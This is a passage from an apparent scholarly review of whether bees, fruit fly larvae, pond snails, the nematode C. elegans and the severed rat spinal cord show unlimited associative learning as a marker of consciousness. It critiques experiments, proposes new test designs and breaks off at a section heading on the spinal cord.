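The experiment also did not establish whether bees add up the values of features when the task doesn't require them to do otherwise. *Higher-order discrimination learning by honey bees in a virtual environment* (Buatois, Laroche and colleagues, 2018) tested this with tethered bees that walked on a treadmill while a screen responded to their movements. Bees that had found sugar only at a blue grating, or only at a green one, afterwards chose a blue-green grating about as often as the color they knew. This is what we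 would expect if bees add values, because the second color has no value yet. Bees that had found sugar at the blue-green grating also chose it and the single colors about equally. That fits strict adding less well, because each color should then have only part of the value.

Another 20 bees then had negative patterning training, with 16 rewarded trials on single colors and 16 unrewarded trials on the blue-green grating. In the 40 tests that followed, two for each bee, the bees turned first to the single color 22 times and to the combination 12 times, and made no choice 6 times. The difference was significant in the researchers' statistical model, but it is not large. If each choice were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time. Only five bees turned first to the single color and looked at it longer in both tests. The free-flight experiments are therefore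 better evidence that bees can learn visual combinations, although the treadmill gives researchers more control over what a bee sees.

### Learning from a signal of a signal

After earlier attempts to show second-order conditioning in bees had been inconclusive, Hussaini, Komischke and colleagues (2007) tried again with odors in *Forward and backward second-order Pavlovian conditioning in honeybees*. Bees first learned that odor A came with sugar and odor B did not. They then smelled a new odor, C, which began shortly before either A or B and partly overlapped with it. Of the bees that received C and then A, 40 percent extended their tongues, compared with 20 percent of those that received C and then B. In a second experiment, the rate was again 40 percent when C came before A, but 20 percent when A came first.

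These comparisons make it unlikely that the bees had merely become more responsive to smells in general. The order effect also fits the idea that C has to predict A. But most bees did not respond, and the two odors overlapped, so the bees did not have to link odors separated in time. Each signal was a single odor, not a combination whose parts were ambiguous. The result also doesn't show whether the bees associated C with A, with the sugar, or only with the movement of the tongue.

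### Gaps and reversals

Many researchers now accept that bees can learn through trace conditioning, and *How bumblebees manage conflicting information seen on arrival and departure from flowers* (Guiraud, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2025) lists it among bees' established abilities. The main doubt is whether the odor signal really ends before the sugar arrives. Odor molecules may linger in the air or on the antennae after the experimenter shuts off the supply. The brain's response may also outlast the odor. The model of the bee's odor pathway in *Analysis of fast calcium dynamics of honey bee olfactory coding* (Paoli and colleagues, 2024) includes a prolonged "after-smell". If this is still strong when the sugar arrives, the trace procedure is much like a delay procedure for the bee's brain.

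Any animal that bridges a gap must retain some trace, so the trace's existence alone does not count against bees. It matters whether the trace is a fading sensory echo or a memory that the animal actively maintains. The timing of the response could help show which it is, because a bee that waited until the sugar was due would have learned the length of the gap. Accounts of Paoli and colleagues' paper conflict on this timing. A published peer review of the paper notes that the model predicted a shift of the response into the period after the odor, but that real bees showed no such shift. *Trace conditioning*, a review of research on invertebrates by Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), cites the same paper as clear evidence that bees respond when they expect the sugar.

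Researchers have also used distraction to study the trace, a kind of test that Droege and colleagues had proposed. Rivi and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Macri and colleagues that distractors impair trace learning in honeybees, and they take this as a sign of "attention or awareness". In fruit flies, Grover and colleagues found that puffs of air during the gap disrupt both learning and the brain activity that spans the gap. This evidence does not establish awareness, because a puff of air could wipe out a simple trace by setting off competing activity in the same circuit, even in an animal with no awareness.

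Pictures on a screen can vanish at once, which avoids the problem of lingering odors. Guiraud and colleagues trained 53 bumblebees to recognize horizontal or vertical bars behind small feeders. The bees probably could not see the bars while they drank, so they had to connect the food with something they had just seen or were about to see. But the bars stayed in view until a bee landed, so any gap between seeing them and drinking was short and hard to measure.

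The evidence for reversal is firmer. Boitard, Devaud and colleagues (2015), in *GABAergic feedback signaling into the calyces of the mushroom bodies*, describe the usual design, in which bees learn that odor A brings sugar and odor B does not, and then the experimenter switches the two. Bees learn the switch efficiently. In *Appetitive reversal learning differences of two honey bee subspecies with different foraging behaviors*, the odor also ended before the sugar came, so the procedure combined reversal with at least a nominal gap between the two. But the odor came from filter paper in a syringe, and this method does not guarantee that the odor had cleared before the sugar arrived. Reversal, unlike a devaluation test, also lets the bee experience the new outcomes directly.

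### Do the parts add up?

Birch thinks Ginsburg and Jablonka exaggerate what such results establish. They count several abilities as proxies for UAL, including learning about compounds, learning from the results of actions, counting, navigation and using concepts. Some of the evidence from bees is impressive. Giurfa describes bees that learned to choose whichever stimulus matched a sample at the entrance to a maze. Bees trained with colors then matched striped patterns they had not seen before, and bees could also transfer the rule between smell and sight. But Birch thinks it is unclear how conceptual and numerical learning relate to UAL, and evidence for separate components does not show that an animal has them all. As of 2019, no one had tested bees for second-order conditioning with novel compound stimuli.

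Birch accepts that the separate results make it more probable that bees have all the abilities together. How much more depends on whether the abilities form a natural cluster, as Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka later argued. They predicted that brain damage that impairs one ability should also impair the others, and research on the mushroom bodies, the main centers for learning in the insect brain, gives this some support. In an experiment Giurfa describes, bees whose mushroom bodies were injected with an anesthetic could not learn negative patterning with odors, though they could still learn that two odors brought sugar and a mixture of two others did not. Reversal learning also requires the mushroom bodies, and it depends on the same inhibitory feedback to their input region as negative patterning does.

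The feedback may serve only to help a bee hold back its response to something that previously came with sugar, which both tasks require. If so, we can learn little from the overlap about second-order or trace conditioning.

Group results also don't show whether the same bees have the different abilities. About 40 percent of bees responded in the second-order experiments, and 5 of 20 fully succeeded at negative patterning on the treadmill. If both rates held in one group, anywhere from zero to 25 percent of the bees could have both abilities. The 2023 study *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* examined individual differences in reversal learning and negative patterning, but it used different odors for each, so even a bee that succeeded at both would not have shown that it could revise the value of a combination.

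### What a decisive experiment would look like

A direct test would require the same bee to do everything with the same kind of stimulus. Patterns on a screen are the natural choice because the screen can go dark at a precise moment. In the design below, each letter stands for a visual feature, such as a color or an orientation, and the screen goes dark for several seconds after each pattern.

| Stage | What the bee experiences | What it has to do |
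|---|---|---|
| 1. First-order learning | Sugar follows AB and CD; nothing follows AC and BD | Learn about combinations across a gap |
| 2. Second-order learning | EF and GH come before AB; EG and FH come before AC; no sugar | Respond more to EF and GH than to EG and FH |
| 3. Revaluation | Bitter quinine follows AB and CD; sugar follows AC and BD | Switch its responses within a few trials |
| 4. Final test | EF, GH, EG and FH appear with no outcome | Apply the new values to the earlier signals |

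No single feature predicts sugar in the first stage, and none predicts AB in the second, so a bee that adds up features would fail both stages. A control group would receive the second-stage patterns in the opposite order, as in Hussaini and colleagues' experiment. The second stage would also need to be short or include reminders, because AB loses value each time it appears without sugar.

The first three stages cover the five features of UAL. The fourth stage demands more than UAL does, because an animal may link a second-order signal only to a response and still revise its first-order values quickly. But a bee that passed it would have combined things it learned at different times, much as a rat does in a devaluation test.

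Neither Giurfa's 2025 review of higher-order learning in bees nor Rivi and colleagues' 2026 review of trace conditioning reports such an experiment. The experiment would be hard to do. Since only a quarter of the bees fully passed a two-color problem on the treadmill, many might fail the longer sequence because of fatigue, fading motivation or the artificial setting. Failure would therefore be difficult to interpret, though success would settle the dispute over whether bees have the full set of abilities.

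### Fruit fly larvae and the number of neurons

Adult fruit flies resemble bees in many of these tasks, but their larvae have only about a tenth as many neurons as the adults and a much simpler mushroom body. Sen, El-Keredy and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila*, tested the limits of what these larvae can learn. They put groups of about 30 larvae in dishes, gave them odors and sugar in various arrangements, and counted how many crawled toward an odor.

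The first task was conditioned inhibition, in which an animal learns that a signal means no reward. Larvae that received sugar only when the odor was absent came to find the odor less attractive than did larvae that had received the two together. This confirmed that larvae can learn conditioned inhibition, but a simple mechanism can produce it. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the dish itself comes to predict sugar, so when the odor appears without sugar, the prediction error is negative and the odor's associative strength falls below zero. Conditioned inhibition is also not one of the features of UAL.

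The second task was sensory preconditioning, which tests whether animals link two neutral signals before either has any value. The larvae smelled two odors together three times, then smelled one of them with sugar, and the researchers tested their response to the other. The third task, second-order conditioning, reversed the two training stages, so the larvae smelled one odor with sugar before smelling the two odors together. Sen and colleagues found no evidence of either kind of learning, though adult flies and honeybees show both.

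This fits the idea that larvae have limited associative learning while adults have something closer to UAL. But the method may partly explain the failures. In the basic procedure, the larvae smelled both odors at once, whereas second-order conditioning in bees depended on the new odor coming first. The second stage can also produce the opposite effect, because a signal presented with a previously rewarded one, but without the reward, may become an inhibitor (Mahoney, 2024). If the larvae learned a little of both, the two effects could cancel out.

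The study therefore shows that a larval brain has enough neurons for conditioned inhibition, but it doesn't establish a minimum number for the other abilities. The larva's apparent failure at second-order conditioning may come from how its neurons connect rather than how few it has, and Sen and colleagues discuss four aspects of the brain's organization that could be responsible. Neuron counts are an even poorer guide to trace conditioning, since according to Rivi and colleagues, *C. elegans* can learn across gaps of seconds between stimuli with only 302 neurons.

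### The pond snail as a borderline case

The great pond snail, *Lymnaea stagnalis*, can learn across far longer gaps than the bee can. In the standard experiment, the snail tastes sugar and later receives potassium chloride, a noxious salt solution that suppresses feeding. Afterwards it feeds less when it tastes sugar, even if the salt came minutes or hours after the sugar.

Rivi and colleagues describe the direct evidence for ordinary trace conditioning in *Lymnaea* as limited. Taste aversion may be a special case, since rats also learn to avoid a new food that made them ill hours later. A snail in a quiet dish may connect the sugar with the salt only because nothing else happened in between. The sugar also fails UAL's novelty requirement, because it makes a snail feed without training.

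Rivi and colleagues propose two kinds of memory that might bridge the gap. The first is a sensory trace that fades within seconds or minutes. The second lasts longer, depends on attention and is stronger for signals that matter to the animal. They have designed an experiment to separate the two but have not reported results. Snails would taste either ordinary sugar or carrot, which is new to them and more attractive, then receive the salt after 15 seconds, one to three minutes or five minutes. Half of them would also be exposed to a brief flow of water during the gap, as a distraction.

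If the memory depends only on the sensory trace, distraction should disrupt it most when the gap is long and the food is ordinary. Carrot should make the memory more resistant to distraction. The researchers would also record when a snail stops feeding. A snail that stops as soon as it tastes the food has learned that the salt is coming, while one that keeps feeding until the salt is due has also learned when it will arrive.

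Snails pose a problem for inferring UAL from only some of its features. Birch notes that snails have also shown second-order conditioning, though not with novel compound stimuli. An animal capable of second-order conditioning and of learning across long time gaps has two of the five features, but Ginsburg and Jablonka include only cephalopods, such as octopuses, in their list of conscious molluscs. If two or three features are enough evidence for an insect, they need a reason to require more for a snail.

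### Testing conscious vision in bees directly

Vision tests may offer another way to look for experience in bees, besides learning experiments. Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka (2026), in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, propose adapting tests that separate conscious from unconscious vision in people and monkeys. People with blindsight do badly at tasks that require flexible use of what they see, while bees do well at several of these, such as recognizing by touch an object they have only seen. Tamietto and colleagues predict that bees will also be able to tell apart rectangles of different proportions, which people with blindsight cannot do.

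The comparison with blindsight is a reason to investigate further, but blindsight results from damage to a visual system that normally relies on the cortex. An intact insect brain may unconsciously produce flexible behavior that a damaged human brain cannot. Tamietto and colleagues' proposed tests are more informative because they could reveal two ways of seeing in the same animal.

In one of these tests, a cue appears on one side, then a target appears on the other. People and monkeys who consciously see the cue use it to find the target faster, but a cue too faint or brief to be consciously seen slows them down. If bees showed the same reversal, it would resemble the pattern of disruption that Birch proposed to look for, with the same signal having opposite effects depending on how the brain processes it. In other tests, a bee could decline a difficult choice, or stake a larger or smaller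 reward on having chosen correctly. These tests measure confidence, which a simple device could also calculate from the strength of a signal. Researchers could also show each eye a different image. People then see the two images alternate, and flies already show a similar alternation in behavior and brain activity.

Chittka and colleagues consider basic associative learning too weak a criterion for consciousness. Their objection doesn't rule out UAL as a criterion, but they prefer to gather many kinds of evidence. This includes findings that bees respond more readily to an ambiguous signal after a surprise reward, and that bumblebees that have survived simulated spider attacks sometimes flee from safe flowers.

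They are wary of relying on such behavior too. Animals given inescapable shocks often stop trying to get away even when escape becomes possible. This looks like hopelessness, but decapitated cockroaches do the same. Antidepressants relieve this state in some intact insects, but Chittka and colleagues doubt the drugs would have any effect on an animal whose brain is disconnected from its body.

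## The nematode C. elegans

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm a millimeter long that lives for about three weeks. In its usual hermaphrodite form it has 302 neurons in its whole body, while a honeybee's brain has about 3,300 times as many. *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) reports about 8,000 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly between cells. Biologists have mapped all this wiring, so they can sometimes trace a learned change in behavior to particular cells.

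Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that nematodes have associative learning but not UAL. Birch and colleagues call such claims of absence "very tentative" and say that future experiments could easily refute them. According to Becerra and colleagues, the case against UAL in C. elegans was that nobody had shown that the worm learns about combinations as such, and that it had failed at trace conditioning. The trace conditioning failure now looks doubtful.

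Failing a test of unlimited associative learning (UAL) would not show that the worm feels nothing, since UAL is only a positive marker. But if the worm passed, the proposal that UAL marks consciousness would be harder to accept, because many people doubt that 302 neurons could support experience.

### Salt, smell and combinations

Worms crawl toward many salts and odors, and researchers often train them by pairing one of these with hunger. In *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans is Due to Interference*, Merritt, Melkis and colleagues (2019) kept worms without food for an hour with ammonium chloride, a salt, then for a second hour with both the salt and benzaldehyde, an odor. Worms exposed only to the odor in the second hour learned to move away from it. Those with the earlier salt training learned significantly less about the odor, in 12 tests per group. The effect also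 appeared when the salt and odor were swapped, in 6 tests per group.

This effect is called blocking. Kamin had found it in rats, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule explains it, though in worms it was only partial. Blocking is a poor guide to UAL. Merritt and colleagues cite work in which the sea slug *Aplysia*, supposedly a limited learner, appears to show blocking, while fruit flies, which Ginsburg and Jablonka credit with UAL, do not.

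But the Rescorla-Wagner rule may be the wrong explanation for blocking in the worm. Mutants that showed no sign of having learned about the salt still showed blocking. Under the rule, a salt with no associative strength doesn't reduce the prediction error, so these mutants should have learned about the odor normally. A molecular change that odor learning requires also occurred in blocked worms. Merritt and colleagues suggest that blocked worms store the memory but have trouble retrieving it. If so, worms and rats may produce the same behavior by different means, and it is risky to infer a brain's architecture from what an animal learns.

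Another of their results comes closer to showing learning about a combination. All the worms below went without food for two hours and could then approach or avoid the odor.

| First hour | Second hour | Salt throughout the test dish? | Learned avoidance of the odor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Odor | No | Full |
| No signal | Salt and odor | No | Reduced |
| No signal | Salt and odor | Yes | Full |
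| Salt | Salt and odor | No | Reduced |
| Salt | Salt and odor | Yes | Reduced |

In the third row, the salt was spread evenly through the dish, so it could not guide the worm in any direction. It must have changed the worm's response to the odor, which the sum of two separate attractions does not explain. But a salt-sensing neuron that strengthens or weakens the odor pathway could produce this result, and that falls far short of an open-ended ability to learn about patterns.

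A stricter test would be negative patterning, in which food follows the salt or the odor alone but not the two together. As evidence for binding, Becerra and colleagues instead list neurons that respond to several senses, networks that combine touch, temperature and chemical signals, and a computer model of the worm's neural activity. But a worm can combine signals to decide where to crawl without being able to learn that a combination predicts something different from its parts.

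### New associations or stronger reflexes

UAL also requires learning about signals with no inborn significance. Such signals are hard to find for the worm because many of the stimuli it can detect already make it move. A 2026 experiment by Nigrini, Amici and Llorente illustrates the difficulty. The researchers looked for conditioned inhibition, in which an animal learns that a signal means another event will not happen.

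The University of Girona's *Learning in the smallest of minds* describes an experiment with twelve trained worms and twelve untrained controls. The stimuli were SDS, a detergent-like chemical that worms tend to avoid, and a light touch with a thin, calibrated fiber. During training, the researchers paired one stimulus with the absence of the other. They varied which stimulus served as the signal, how strong it was, and whether they applied it to the head or the tail. They tested the worms before training, immediately afterwards and three hours later.

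The worms' behavior changed, most strongly right after training and slightly less three hours later, and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. But it depended on the movement that the training had encouraged, not on which signal a worm was supposed to have learned about. Nigrini and colleagues conclude that alpha conditioning is enough to explain the result. In alpha conditioning, training strengthens a response that the animal already makes to a stimulus, and no new association forms.

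A general increase in responsiveness can be mistaken for associative learning. Suppose a touch on the head makes worms back up 40 percent of the time, and detergent also makes them back up. After training in which the touch comes before the detergent, the touch makes them back up 60 percent of the time. The worms may have learned to expect the detergent, or so much backing up may have made the reversal circuit easier to trigger. To find out, an experimenter could give other worms the same touches and the same detergent at unrelated times. If their figure also rises to 60 percent, the pairing did not matter. If only the paired group's figure rises, the pairing did matter, but it may have only strengthened an existing reflex. To rule that out, the experimenter needs a signal that had no effect before training, or a response that the signal did not produce before.

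Every claim of complex learning in a small animal needs controls of this kind. A worm can do little more than crawl forward, back up, pause or turn, so a learned response will often look like one the worm already had. A stronger reflex could be mistaken for trace conditioning if it persisted across the gap between stimuli, or for second-order conditioning if training had made the worm more likely to back away from any odor. Bronfman and colleagues excluded *Aplysia* from UAL for a similar reason.

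The experiment was small. If each of the three varied factors had two settings, the twelve trained worms were spread across eight combinations, which leaves little chance of detecting an effect specific to one signal. The control worms had no training at all, so comparing them with the trained worms does not separate learning from the after-effects of repeated touch and detergent. The result therefore shows that this behavior can be explained without conditioned inhibition, but it does not show that worms are incapable of it. The university's summary suggests that true conditioned inhibition requires a much more complex nervous system, which is doubtful because fruit fly larvae, the next simplest case, can learn it.

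Alpha conditioning also cannot explain everything that worms learn. Nishijima and Maruyama (2017), in *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, paired 1-nonanol, an odor that worms innately avoid, with potassium chloride, a salt that attracts them. The pairing made the odor attractive, whereas alpha conditioning would have strengthened the existing response and made the worms avoid the odor more. However, the odor was not a novel stimulus in the UAL sense, because it already had an innate value for the worms.

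In *Association of Two Opposing Responses Results in the Emergence of a Novel Conditioned Response*, Pribic, Black and colleagues (2022) paired a vibrating tone, which makes worms back up, with blue light, which makes them crawl forward. In each of five trials, the researchers played the tone for five seconds and switched on the light for the last three. They expected to find alpha conditioning. When they later played the tone alone, however, the worms did not back up more but spent more time paused. Worms that had received only tones, only lights or neither mostly did not show this change, although the tone-only group also paused more at the ten-minute test.

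Pausing was a new response to the tone, but it may not have required a new kind of link. Pribic and colleagues point out that the tone might now activate both the backward and the forward circuit, which would cancel each other out. No group received tones and lights at unrelated times, so the combined after-effects of the two stimuli could also explain the pausing.

The best evidence that worms can learn about a neutral signal comes from two conference abstracts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *C. elegans Can Learn To Associate a Temporally Precise Delivery of Paired Stimuli*, Lee and Horvitz (2021) paired a neutral odor with short-wavelength light, which is noxious to worms and makes them back up. Afterwards the worms backed up at the odor alone, but only if the two stimuli had come in the right order and close together in time. Because the order mattered, general excitability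 is an unlikely explanation. An earlier abstract, *A trial-by-trial associative-learning paradigm*, reports that worms also learned to stop feeding at the odor, and that they learned the two responses independently. Neither abstract gives the number of worms or how often they responded, so it is hard to judge how strong the learning was.

### Time gaps and chains of signals

In an earlier paper, *Investigating C. elegans Learning as a Possible Approach to the Study of Consciousness*, Bhatla and Horvitz of the same laboratory started from the link between trace conditioning and awareness in people. They planned to pair odors with violet light or carbon dioxide and, if worms could learn across a time gap between the two, to look for mutants that could not. The genes involved might also matter for perception in other animals.

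The first results on trace conditioning were apparently negative. Becerra and colleagues cite Bhatla's 2014 thesis, *Tasting light through hydrogen peroxide*, as evidence that the worm cannot learn this way, and Bronfman and colleagues relied on that negative result. But Lee and Horvitz later reported that worms did learn when a gap separated the odor from the light, and Rivi and colleagues also accept that they can.

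Lingering odors could explain the worms' success, as they could for trace conditioning in bees, and Lee and Horvitz's abstracts do not give the length of the gap. If the finding is sound, however, supporters of UAL can either accept that trace conditioning alone is weak evidence of the rest of the package or raise their estimate of the probability that worms have the rest. Birch and colleagues must raise theirs somewhat, because they predict that finding one of the five abilities in a species makes the others more likely.

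No known experiment has tested second-order conditioning in worms. Becerra and colleagues list "second order learning" among the worm's possible abilities, but they cite Merritt and colleagues' work on blocking and context. Merritt and colleagues call these effects "higher-order" because one piece of learning affects another. Second-order conditioning requires a signal that is paired only with another signal, but in these experiments the worms went without food in the presence of every signal.

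The missing experiment seems feasible. Researchers would first pair an odor with an unpleasant stimulus, then present a second, neutral odor just before the first. Lee and Horvitz's worms forgot within minutes, which leaves little time for a second stage, but worms can remember for longer. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes training that paired the odor of 1-propanol with acid. The memory lasted three hours when trials ran without a break and 24 hours when they were spaced out.

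### From smell to turning

Learned odor preference shows how much flexibility a small circuit can produce. A worm searching for food crawls forward in runs, occasionally backing up and turning in a new direction. The sensory neuron AWC influences when it does this. *Parallel encoding of sensory history and behavioral preference during Caenorhabditis elegans olfactory learning* explains that AWC becomes more active when an attractive odor such as butanone disappears, and that the worm then reverses more often. A worm leaving the odor therefore tends to turn back, while one approaching it tends to keep going. Repeated corrections bring the worm to the source without its needing a map of its surroundings.

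If worms smell butanone while they have no food, they stop being attracted to it. Part of the change happens inside the odor-sensing neuron AWC. In similar learning about benzaldehyde, the signaling protein EGL-4 moves into the neuron's nucleus, and Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that this move is necessary and sufficient for the learning. According to *Nematode mind*, a 2025 study, small RNAs in AWC also contribute by repressing *odr-1*, a gene the neuron needs to detect odors.

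Training also changes how AWC affects other neurons. The butanone researchers gave AWC a channel that opens in blue light, so that they could activate it without any odor. The light triggered reversals in untrained worms but not in worms that had smelled butanone while hungry. Because the light bypasses the machinery for smelling, the training must have weakened the connection between AWC and the cells that drive reversals, though the experiment does not identify which synapse changed. This weakening explains the behavior fairly well, since a trained worm that leaves the odor behind no longer receives the signal to turn back. But on its own it would only make the worm indifferent to butanone, so active avoidance probably requires further changes. *Nematode mind* attributes short-term butanone memory to AWC and interneurons together, and long-term memory only to deeper layers of the network.

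This explanation does not mention what butanone smells like to the worm. *Quining qualia again*, a 2026 paper skeptical of private felt qualities, makes the same point about the worm's responses to salt and heat, but cautions against concluding that the worm has no experience. The caution is reasonable, because an equally complete account of a human brain's circuits might not mention feelings either.

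### Values that change with conditions

In a loose sense, the worm easily revises the value it gives a stimulus. Becerra and colleagues describe worms whose attraction to table salt turned into strong repulsion after at least 15 minutes with salt and no food. The repulsion wore off in less than five minutes. The switch depends on changes in the sensitivity of three sensory neurons. Worms can also switch between approaching and avoiding carbon dioxide, depending on their recent exposure to it. They will also cross a copper barrier, which they normally avoid, to reach an attractive odor, and hunger influences this decision.

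Jablonka and Ginsburg's 2025 list requires that the same pattern have different values in different conditions, and that the animal trade one need off against another. The worm nearly meets both requirements, except that its "pattern" is usually a single chemical. Such behavior is therefore weak evidence by itself. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, report the criticism that the mechanism behind the worm's trade-offs is plausibly too simple to support conscious experience.

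Becerra and colleagues find that nobody has shown strict, long-term reversal learning with arbitrary signals in C. elegans. The worm's repulsion from salt does not qualify, because it fades without further training and may be a built-in response to salt without food.

Outcome devaluation is an even harder test, as the butanone circuit illustrates. Suppose a worm learns that an odor leads to a certain food, and later, with the odor absent, the food makes it ill. If the worm stored the first lesson only as a changed connection from AWC, the illness won't affect that connection, and the worm will keep approaching the odor, like the model-free agent that kept choosing the lever. To pass, the worm would also have to store which food the odor leads to. A full worm might also ignore the odor, but if it lost interest in every food equally, this would show only a loss of appetite.

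The evidence on flexible values that Becerra and colleagues summarize includes no devaluation test, but the components of one exist. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*, a 2025 review, describes worms that found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze on five trials. On the next five trials, without a food cue, they still favored that arm. Dopamine-deficient mutants behaved normally during training but chose the correct arm less often in the test. Worms also learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill, even if the bacteria attracted them at first.

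An experimenter could therefore train worms to find one kind of bacteria in the maze, let the same bacteria make them ill in a separate dish, and return them to a clean, empty maze. A control group would fall ill from different bacteria. If only the first group stopped choosing the arm where they had found the food, the worms would have matched the mealworms' result. As with the mealworms, a Pavlovian link between the arm and the food could also explain the finding.

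### Unable, untested or badly tested

A missing ability may mean that the worm lacks the capacity, that nobody has looked for it, or that the test did not suit the animal. How much a failure counts depends on how likely a capable worm would have been to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that worms have a certain ability, and that worms without it always fail. If worms with the ability would pass a well-designed test 95 percent of the time, a failure reduces the probability from 50 percent to about 5 percent:

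0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.05

If the initial probability that C. elegans has a learning ability is 50 percent, and worms with that ability would pass a poorly designed test only 30 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 41 percent. If nobody has run a test, it stays at 50 percent.

For negative patterning, second-order conditioning and devaluation, the worm seems to be in this last position. Failures can be misleading. In trace conditioning, a negative result stood for years before the same laboratory reported success. The strongest evidence of a real incapacity would be that worms repeatedly fail an advanced task but learn a simpler version with the same signals in the same apparatus. Nigrini and colleagues' experiment found no new association of any kind, so it does not provide this evidence.

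Unsuitable tests are a particular risk with this animal. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* notes that researchers have used electric shock with fruit flies and *Aplysia*, but that most aversive training of worms relies on starvation. Hunger builds up slowly, so it is a poor outcome for studying gaps of a few seconds. Light is better because an experimenter can switch it on at a precise moment. Birch and colleagues' example of a compound stimulus, a striped, buzzing insect, would also be useless for an animal that cannot see images. A fair compound for a worm might combine a salt, an odor and a temperature.

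The philosopher Kristin Andrews, whom Grilo (2025) quotes in a post about *The Conscious Nematode*, recalls that some thirty years ago researchers took it for granted that *C. elegans* was too simple to learn at all. Andrews and Irvine draw opposite lessons from what researchers have since found the worm can do. Irvine assumes that the worm is not conscious and concludes that associative learning, trade-offs and receptors for harmful stimuli are invalid as markers of pain. Andrews argues that several of these markers, applied consistently, would count as substantial evidence that nematodes are sentient.

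The same dispute would arise if a worm ever showed all five features of UAL. Settling it would take an independent reason to think that the worm lacks experience, such as the one given by Barron and Klein, whose view Becerra and colleagues discuss. They argue that consciousness requires an integrated model of the body in its surroundings, and that the worm lacks the spatial memory to build one. Their evidence is that a hungry worm moves about at random instead of heading for a place where it once found food. The maze results weaken that argument, though a worm could also have passed the test with only a learned tendency to turn left or right.

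## The spinal cord cut off from the brain

Human patients seem to supply independent evidence about the severed spinal cord, of a kind that is missing for the worm. As Grau, Hudson and colleagues explain in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (2024), a complete injury at chest level paralyzes a person's legs and removes all feeling below the waist. Researchers create the same separation in rats by cutting the cord high in the back. The rat can still use its forelegs, but no nerve signal from its hind legs or tail can reach its brain. The lower cord still learns from shocks to a hind leg, so it is a hard test for any criterion based on learning.

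### Learning to hold up a leg

Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) describe the main experiment in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*. A rat with a severed spinal cord, called the master, rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. One paw carries an electrode above a dish of salt solution. When the leg droops, the electrode touches the solution and completes a circuit, which shocks a muscle in the lower leg and makes the leg jerk up. The shock stops once the electrode leaves the solution. A second rat, the yoked partner, receives the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg is. A third rat gets no shocks.

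Early versions of the experiment compared how long each leg spent in the solution. In 1976 Church and Lerner objected that a master could do better than its partner without learning anything. Every touch sends the master's leg straight back up, whereas the partner's leg may lie in the solution until the master's next touch. Grau and colleagues therefore measure how long the leg stays up each time. For each minute, they divide the seconds spent out of the solution by the number of lifts plus one. Some invented figures show why this is better:

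| Leg | Lifts in one minute | Seconds in solution | Average time held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master, reflex only | 29 | 3 | 57 / 30 = 1.9 seconds |
| Yoked partner, reflex only | 14 | 15 | 45 / 15 = 3.0 seconds |
| Master that has learned | 5 | 0.6 | 59.4 / 6 = 9.9 seconds |

The first leg seems to have learned something, judging by its time in the solution. But it was held up for less time than its partner, and only the third leg stands out on that measure.

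In the real experiment, the masters held their legs up for longer and longer over 30 minutes, while the yoked partners did not. The shocks had to be moderate, because weak ones soon lost their effect and very strong ones produced only the mechanical pattern that Church and Lerner had described. Learning disappeared when the shock began 100 milliseconds after the leg touched the solution, but not when it ended 100 milliseconds late, so the cord learns from what starts the shock rather than from what stops it.

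Grau and colleagues then gave all three groups shocks that depended on leg position. The former masters learned faster than rats new to shock. The former yoked partners did not learn at all, although their legs responded more often than the other groups' legs and so gave them plenty of opportunity to learn. In later experiments, six minutes of uncontrollable shock (about 180 shocks of 80 milliseconds each) blocked learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the other leg or the tail had the same effect.

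In an intact animal, many people would call this helplessness. Chittka and colleagues doubted that antidepressants would relieve such a state in an animal whose brain was disconnected from its body. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, temporarily restores learning in the severed cord, as it does in intact rats after uncontrollable shock. This does not refute their doubt, because naltrexone is not an antidepressant, but it suggests that responding to a drug as an intact animal would is weak evidence of a felt state, at least for anyone who thinks the cord feels nothing.

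### The neurons involved, and a memory in the muscle

In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (*Science*, 2024), Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues identified some of the cells behind this kind of learning, using mice in much the same arrangement. The masters were holding their legs up after only ten minutes, according to *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, an account from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where one of the team works. When the researchers swapped the roles the next day, the former masters still held their legs up, although the shocks no longer depended on leg position.

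The team also tested six types of genetically modified mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Mice did not learn when the disabled neurons were those that express the gene *Ptf1a*, near the back of the cord. Silencing these neurons made no difference in the role-swapping test, which depended on a second type that expresses *En1* and lies toward the belly. Silencing the *En1* neurons the day after training made the cord behave as if it had never learned. When the original conditions returned on the second day, normal mice reached the safe position faster than before, and exciting the *En1* neurons increased that speed by 80 percent.

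Part of the change may be in the muscle rather than the cord. Grau and colleagues report in their 2024 review that after 30 minutes of training, a rat's leg stayed up even when they cut the nerve to the muscle or removed the segment of cord that the learning requires. Training had made the muscle more responsive to acetylcholine, the chemical that makes it contract. Stimulating the nerve and the muscle together produced a similar change without input from the cord. This need not conflict with the mouse results, because the mice were tested for recall a day later, while these rats had just finished training.

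A memory may also be stored in a different place from where the learning happened. Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for changing the strength of a spinal reflex. After long training, the change persisted after the cord was cut. As *Metaplasticity and behavior* explains, the brain had learned the connection between reflex and reward, and the cord had stored the result. *Calpains at the Crossroads of Spinal Cord Physiology, Plasticity, and Pathology*, a 2025 review, still ranks such reflex training among the most powerful ways to study the cord's capacity for change. But training with the brain connected shows little about what the cord can learn alone. Testing that requires training after the cut, as in the leg experiments.

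### Scoring the cord on unlimited associative learning

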